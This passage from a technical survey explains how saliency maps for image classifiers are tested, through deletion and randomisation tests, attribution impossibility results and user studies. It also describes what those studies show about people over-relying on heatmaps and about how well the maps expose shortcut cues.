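Deletion tests use the same network that the map explains. They remove pixels or regions in the order that the map ranks them and record the class score after each step. The faster the score falls, the better the map identifies the parts of the image that the prediction depends on. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred image and restore the regions in the same order, as in the comparison between XRAI and Grad-CAM.

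*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, uses both randomisation and deletion tests. It calls what randomisation tests, a map's dependence on the model's learned parameters, "sensitivity". It calls what deletion tests, a map's agreement with the model's response to changed inputs, "faithfulness", and notes that other writers use "faithfulness" for both. A map can have one property without the other. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation did badly on sensitivity but well on faithfulness.

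Deleted pixels have to be replaced with something. A photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the evidence has gone. Comparing with random deletions helps. Suppose the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 after deleting the top 10% of regions, and from 0.9 to 0.5 after deleting a random 10%. Damage to the picture could account for 0.4 of the first drop, so only the remaining 0.2 supports the map.

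The material used to fill the deleted pieces also changes the result. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture, so the images are less unusual than those filled with random pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, reports that results also depend on the size of the deleted pieces and on whether the test follows the score of the predicted class or the true class. Two deletion scores are comparable only if all these choices match.

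Another approach is to delete the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and train a new network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Hooker and colleagues, who introduced this benchmark, found that several attribution methods performed similarly to a random ranking. But the new network may use clues that the original did not use. If a scan has the hospital's name in two corners and the original network used only the left one, a correct map highlights the left corner. Deleting that corner and retraining might not reduce accuracy, because the new network can use the name in the right corner.

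Binder and colleagues observe that both tests create something implausible, an image in the case of deletion and a model in the case of randomisation. They consider deletion more relevant because it at least concerns the trained model that people will use.

### Shifted inputs and manipulated maps

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a result by Kindermans and colleagues, who added a constant to a network's input and adjusted the network so that its output stayed the same. Some saliency methods nevertheless gave a different map.

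Shifting a model's inputs can change an attribution even when the model is adjusted to give the same outputs. Suppose a model with one input computes $f(x) = 2x$, so that $f(1) = 2$. If every input increases by 1, the model $g(x) = 2(x - 1)$ gives the same outputs, so that $g(2) = 2$. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input doubles from 2 to 4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also gives 4, because $g(0) = -2$. In this example, its attribution changes because a baseline of 0 now corresponds to an original input of $-1$. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 along with the input returns the attribution to 2. Software makes this kind of shift when it subtracts the average colour from photographs.

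People can also manipulate maps on purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who altered input images to change a network's map arbitrarily while keeping its prediction the same. These alterations can be imperceptible. Attention heatmaps have a related weakness, since Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce essentially the same predictions.

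A manipulated map may still be faithful to the model. A network's gradient can differ between two images that look identical, so the map may correctly describe the gradient for an image that someone chose to be unrepresentative. This matters most when whoever supplies the image has a reason to hide what the model uses, such as a company facing an audit. For ordinary photographs, recomputing the map on a few slightly noisy copies shows whether it is stable enough to interpret.

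### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that some attribution methods, even when computed correctly, can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both in this group. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, and covers common uses such as describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features the model should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision.

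Two different functions of one feature can have the same attribution. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 5x - 4x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 in each case. But increasing the input slightly raises $f$ and lowers $g$, whose slope at 1 is −3. A reader therefore can't tell from the attribution alone whether slightly increasing the feature would raise or lower the score.

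The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but they need not fail on every model. It does not apply to a class containing only linear models, where complete and linear methods give the same attributions and the sign does show the effect of increasing a feature. It also does not cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which do not satisfy completeness but have other faults. Attributions keep their literal meaning, since the feature in the example did account for a rise of 1 from the baseline.

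Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the two functions, computing the output at 1.1 is enough, since $f$ gives 1.1 and $g$ gives 0.66. This direct evaluation can outperform many complex attribution methods. It is less practical when nobody knows which of a million pixels to change, but an attribution map can then suggest where to start.

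*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that attributions to single features fail even on extremely simple functions if the features are correlated. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. This is a reason to score whole regions of a photograph or whole phrases, provided that the groups match what the model combines.

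### The order in which to run the checks

Cheap checks that could disqualify a figure should come first. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a procedure for reading a model's neurons, makes a similar division. Two control tests act as a gate, and researchers should read nothing from the model if either fails. The results of seven other checks do not block the analysis but state its limits. For a saliency map, a workable order is:

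1. **Compare the map with the image alone.** Draw the output of an edge detector in the colours of the figure. For methods that multiply by the input, also draw the image multiplied by random numbers. This takes seconds and shows how much of the picture needs no model.
2. **Randomise the whole network about 20 times.** Use the same class and display settings, and put all the maps on one scale. If the figure shows magnitudes, compare magnitudes, leaving out pixels that match the baseline. If the trained map does not stand out, change the method or the display before going further.
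3. **Check stability.** Recompute the map on slightly noisy copies and with another reasonable baseline, and make no claim about details that come and go.
4. **Run a deletion test.** Include random deletions of the same size and at least two kinds of filling.
5. **Test the method on a planted cue.** This requires training a network, so one test can serve all the figures that use the same method and a similar architecture. Training on shuffled labels costs about as much and is worthwhile when the claim concerns what the model learned from its labels.
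6. **Test the caption's claim directly.** If the caption says that the classifier used the bird's beak, edit the beak out and run the classifier again.

The checks should cover more than the image in the figure, which someone probably chose because its map looked good. *GNN-VIEW* repeated its tests on 50 forecasts chosen at random and on the 50 with the largest errors. Testing forecasts with large errors is important because developers often want the map to explain them.

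## What readers conclude from saliency maps

Readers can draw a false conclusion from a saliency map even when the map depends on the model and passes a deletion test. Suppose a map highlights a dog's head. The classifier may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the muzzle, and the map could look the same in each case because it shows only where the evidence is. Readers often assume the classifier used the feature they would have cited themselves.

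Maps for the correct class and a wrong class can also look alike. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin showed two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first would probably accept it as a good explanation, even though the second supports the wrong class equally well.

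Putting both maps on a shared scale might show a difference in strength, but not which features of the dog contributed to the flute score. *Feature Accentuation* makes the same point with an iguana that raises the scores of several classes. A map for each class marks the important region but does not show what in that region affects the class's score.

To test whether people draw correct conclusions from saliency maps, researchers give them a task, such as predicting the model's next answer, and compare those who have maps with those who do not. Asking people which display they prefer, as in the ophthalmologists' test, does not measure this understanding.

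### Predicting what a network will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict a network's answers for 14 new photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in half of the tasks and a horse in the other half. For each new photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers. The network had been right about six of these, had missed the animal in three and had reported an absent animal in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

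Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than the 71% they would have scored by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs. Seeing the network's classification scores made no significant difference. The researchers chose photographs with middling scores because pilot participants found high-scoring ones easy and borderline ones almost impossible.

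Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The group that saw saliency maps apparently scored 49.2% on false alarms and 43.8% on misses, which would mean the maps helped mostly with misses. But the study did not fully balance the order of the tasks, so Alqaraawi and colleagues draw no conclusions about particular kinds of error.

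The maps changed what people paid attention to. Of the features that participants with maps thought the network used, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. The figure was 54.6% for participants without maps, who mentioned the background or colour more often. If poor contrast or lighting caused an error, the maps may have drawn attention away from the cause, since no particular pixel contains it. The map for an animal the network missed is often nearly blank, and it cannot show what would have let the network recognise it.

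Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an earlier experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which saliency maps did not help people predict the behaviour of a multimodal model that answers questions about pictures. The maps covered the image, the words of the question or both.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, show that the benefit of saliency maps depends heavily on the task. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Three times, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones without any maps. Withholding the maps during the test matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching participants anything about the model.

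Each participant was assigned to one condition. One group trained without maps, and another saw maps of visually conspicuous areas that had nothing to do with the model. This second group shows whether people do better merely because a colourful picture keeps them interested. The researchers measured the usefulness of a method by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}.$$

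A ratio above 1 means that the maps helped. These are the average accuracies over the three tests:

| Shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM helped significantly, with a ratio of 1.34, as did SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image. In the second task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. Maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped laypeople learn what distinguished the two families. Grad-CAM's advantage there was not significant, perhaps because its grid is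 too coarse to show veins and leaf edges.

No method helped with the third task, predicting when a standard ImageNet classifier would call an animal a kit fox or a red fox. Colin and colleagues attribute this to saliency maps showing where the important pixels are but not what the network detects there. If a map highlights the snow beside a husky, the reader can guess that snow matters. A highlight on a fox's ear is less helpful because both kinds of fox have ears, and the map doesn't show whether the network uses the ear's width, point or colour.

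To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how much participants already knew about the subject.

Scores on deletion tests did not predict which maps would help people. For huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods scored among the best on deletion. A deletion test can show that a map highlights the right pixels, but a person still has to infer from those pixels a rule that works on new photographs.

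### Judging whether a prediction is right

People who work with a classifier more often have to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, gave this task to 320 laypeople. Everyone saw a photograph, the network's label for it and its confidence score. Some also saw one of the following:

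- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which looks for the set of pixels that gives the highest class score
- a map of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate program that does not consult the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class

The results for ordinary ImageNet photographs are among the best evidence for heatmaps. A rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best result with a heatmap was 88.8%. But maps of conspicuous objects also raised accuracy well above the automatic rule's, so at least part of the benefit did not require information about how the classifier worked. The maps may have made people look harder at the object.

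The benefit disappeared when the photographs showed dog breeds, which most people cannot identify. The automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse than this whether they had heatmaps or only the confidence score. On ImageNet, participants could use what they already knew about teapots and buses, but someone who does not know the breeds cannot tell from a heatmap over a dog's body whether the label is right.

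In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each to test several kinds of visual explanation. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and a Grad-CAM map, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For photographs of everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

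Acceptance at these rates carries very little information. If a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, the share of accepted predictions that are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.724}{0.8 \times 0.724 + 0.2 \times 0.672} \approx 0.81.$$

The reader's approval has raised the chance that a prediction is right from 80% to 81%.

In another task, participants saw maps for four candidate classes, without the class names, and chose the one they thought was right. When the network classified a bird correctly, participants picked the right class 71.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the network was wrong, they picked the right class 26.4% of the time. They were better at identifying the class the network had predicted, and did so 53.6% of the time even when the prediction was wrong. The maps therefore carried some information about the network's prediction, but they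 did not help people find the right answer when that prediction was wrong.

*HIVE* compares these choices with guessing, because participants aren't given class names and would have no basis for choosing without the maps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that people's ratings can differ greatly. That criticism mainly concerns models that compare images with stored examples, and applies less to a choice among four maps.

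The 2025 study of colour scales by Labarta and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since its participants judged predictions barely better than chance. Most of the classifiers in the older experiments are far weaker than current image models, so their error rates do not apply to current models. A more accurate model will make fewer errors for readers to catch, but a heatmap of its prediction still doesn't show what the model detected in the highlighted region.

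### When maps expose a shortcut

A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Saliency maps have their best record in finding shortcuts. Maps revealed the notch in the retinal photographs and the headsets in the videos of depressed speakers. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe the original husky and wolf test, in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. Colin's experiment strengthens this result because it measured predictions rather than trust and included a group without maps.

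A shortcut is harder to find when nobody suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on one of three cues: a small hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

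For networks that estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray, the researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only a tag on the image. For the faulty network, which relied on the tag, the structural similarity was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, so the maps did highlight the tag. But it was also 0.46 to 0.61 for a normal network that ignored the tag. Someone who sees a highlighted tag could therefore wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether it does.

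The maps were much less reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Unlike a tag, blur is not a separate object that a reader can recognise in a highlighted area. No map can highlight a cue that is missing from the images a reader examines.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group heard in advance about possible spurious cues and the other did not. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

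| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad maps had some effect, since people who saw them gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. But 3 is a neutral rating, which will not stop a hospital from installing a faulty model.

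*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for explanation methods, but the score doesn't measure what people notice. Maps for a faulty and a normal network could differ in a way that a computer detects easily but a reader overlooks.

The conditions of the husky experiment make its result compatible with the 2022 study. Snow is visible, has a recognisable location and appeared in photographs that participants examined. Participants also saw repeated examples with the network's answers, so they could check their guess. Adebayo and colleagues recommend similar conditions for confirming a suspected visible cue, using images that contain the cue and computing the map for the class it is supposed to favour. A map for another class, or for an image without the cue, might look normal.

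### A test with doctors

Doctors could benefit from maps more than laypeople do, because a doctor can recognise what is in a highlighted region. Sayres and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with both those grades and a heatmap.

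Without help, the doctors detected 79.4% of the cases that were moderate or worse. They detected 87.5% when they saw the predicted grades, and 88.7% when they also saw the heatmap. In all three conditions, they correctly cleared around 96% of the patients without such disease. Most of the improvement therefore came from the grades. In a study that compared only the first and last conditions, all of it would have seemed to come from the heatmap.

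Grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate on patients with the disease but less accurate on patients without it. This may be because a map scaled to its own maximum always highlights something, and a bright speck on a healthy retina can look like a lesion. Accuracy rose during the experiment in every condition, most sharply with heatmaps, so doctors may need practice to use heatmaps well. For most cases, however, grades alone worked as well as grades with heatmaps.

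### Confirmation bias, over-reliance and attractive examples

A reader with confirmation bias starts with a belief and treats the map as support for it. If someone expects a classifier to recognise a bird by its beak, a blob that covers the beak and half the sky will seem to confirm this. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a map covers a beagle and the reader assumes the model answered "beagle", although it answered "grass". Morcos and Leavitt compare reading these maps to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. They add that edges attract human attention, so an outline can look like a sensible explanation even if it does not depend on the model.

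Kim and colleagues attribute their participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their experiment cannot establish this, because no group judged the same predictions without explanations, and people may simply assume that a computer is right. A smaller result in the same paper gives some support for confirmation bias. Participants became slightly worse at choosing among four maps when they learned what the photograph really showed. The researchers suggest that the label led them to favour maps that fitted the object neatly, as someone with a fixed idea of a good explanation would.

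Over-reliance means accepting an answer because an explanation comes with it, without using what the explanation shows. It doesn't require any prior belief about the evidence. The clearest evidence for over-reliance comes from text. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, Lai and Tan found that highlighting words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the highlights were random. Nguyen and colleagues report that explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. If the model is usually right, accepting more of its answers raises accuracy, so the explanation seems to help even though people are no better at spotting errors.

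Nguyen and colleagues altered some of the dog photographs imperceptibly so that the network gave a wrong label. People who saw an explanation tended to accept these wrong labels more often than people who saw only the confidence score. The exception was the group shown maps of conspicuous objects, which tended to reject more labels in general.

People can also value an explanation far more than its effect on their decisions justifies. Participants in *HIVE* said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than the model with them, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. They also rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 after learning their scores.

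The choice of examples can mislead even a reader who has neither of these biases. If a network's maps fall on the object in only 60 of 200 photographs, a figure showing four of those 60 will make the method look much more reliable than it is. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes how papers promote new methods with examples that match human understanding, such as a heatmap of the review fragment "used to be my favorite". A reader naturally prefers the heatmap that colours the phrase as a person would interpret it, but the model may have processed the phrase differently.

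Morcos and Leavitt warn that researchers may select such examples without intending to. They base this on how people in the field work and do not measure how common it is. Training readers to interpret maps carefully would not help, because researchers make the misleading selection before readers see the figure.

### Remedies and how well they have worked

Choosing examples at random prevents an author from picking the best maps, but it can miss rare problems. If a hospital tag appears on 20% of images, the probability that ten random images include at least one tag is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If it appears on 2%, the probability falls to 18%. A figure can therefore combine a random sample with a systematic one that includes errors and images containing any suspected cue. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose examples systematically, by their similarity to the new photograph and by whether the network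 had been right. They did not compare this method with others, and they describe the question of how to choose examples as under-explored.

Maps for rival classes make it harder to mistake a general outline of the object for evidence about one class. In Rudin's example, the flute map shows that the husky map is not specific to huskies. The four-way choice in *HIVE* suggests that this help is limited. Participants could often tell which class the network favoured but not whether it was right. One method in that study, BagNet, adds up a heatmap for each class and predicts the class with the largest total. Participants therefore only had to find the strongest map, and printing each map's total would have given them the answer. For birds, they found the strongest map 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

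Similar training photographs show what the network's predicted class looks like, which a heatmap does not. In Nguyen's study, a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" appeared beside three real lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern made the error obvious. For ordinary dog photographs, people with similar training images were right 82.9% of the time, the only group to beat the automatic rule. Among machine learning researchers, six who used the images averaged 76.7% and five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, but these groups are too small to prove much.

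Showing people similar training images can make a network's errors harder to spot when the classes are nearly identical. In the full set of dog photographs, which had many hard cases and altered images, people shown similar images scored 57.2%, significantly worse than the 61.7% scored by people shown only a confidence score. If the network confuses two breeds, the three examples shown of the wrong breed may look exactly like the dog in the photograph.

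Counterfactual images try to answer "what" directly by changing the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* starts from the original photograph $x_0$ and looks for a version that raises a class score or a neuron's activation $s$ while staying close to the original inside the network:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, s(x) - \lambda\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert \,\big].$$

Here $h$ is the output of an early layer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method resists change. The method also applies random crops and noise at each step. In one example, a network mislabelled a barber's shop as a truck. When the method exaggerated whatever raised the "truck" score, the folds of a curtain turned into the side of a truck. A heatmap over the curtain could not have shown this.

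The method can also add evidence that was not in the original image. When the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in the photograph of the iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the photograph had strongly lowered the network's score for that class. They therefore use an attribution map as a mask, which limits changes to regions that already contributed to the score. The altered image then depends on the attribution method, and errors in that method will affect it.

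Its test with people gave modest results. Participants saw an explanation of why an image strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two similar images would also strongly activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the photographs that most activate the unit, and 58.4% with the altered image. The paper reports a significant advantage for altered images (p = 0.021), but their 2.5-point lead over photographs is small compared with the standard errors of about 5 points. Colin and colleagues also describe an experiment with synthetic images in which neither counterfactual images nor concept-based explanations helped people identify the features that biased a model.

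Sundararajan and colleagues suggested giving doctors a slider for the clipping threshold, which lets readers check whether an impression depends on one setting. None of these experiments tested whether a slider improves understanding, and it could make confirmation bias worse, because someone who expects a beak can raise the threshold until only the beak remains. If the figure opens at a fixed setting and displays the share of the attribution still visible, the reader can at least see how much the adjustment has removed.
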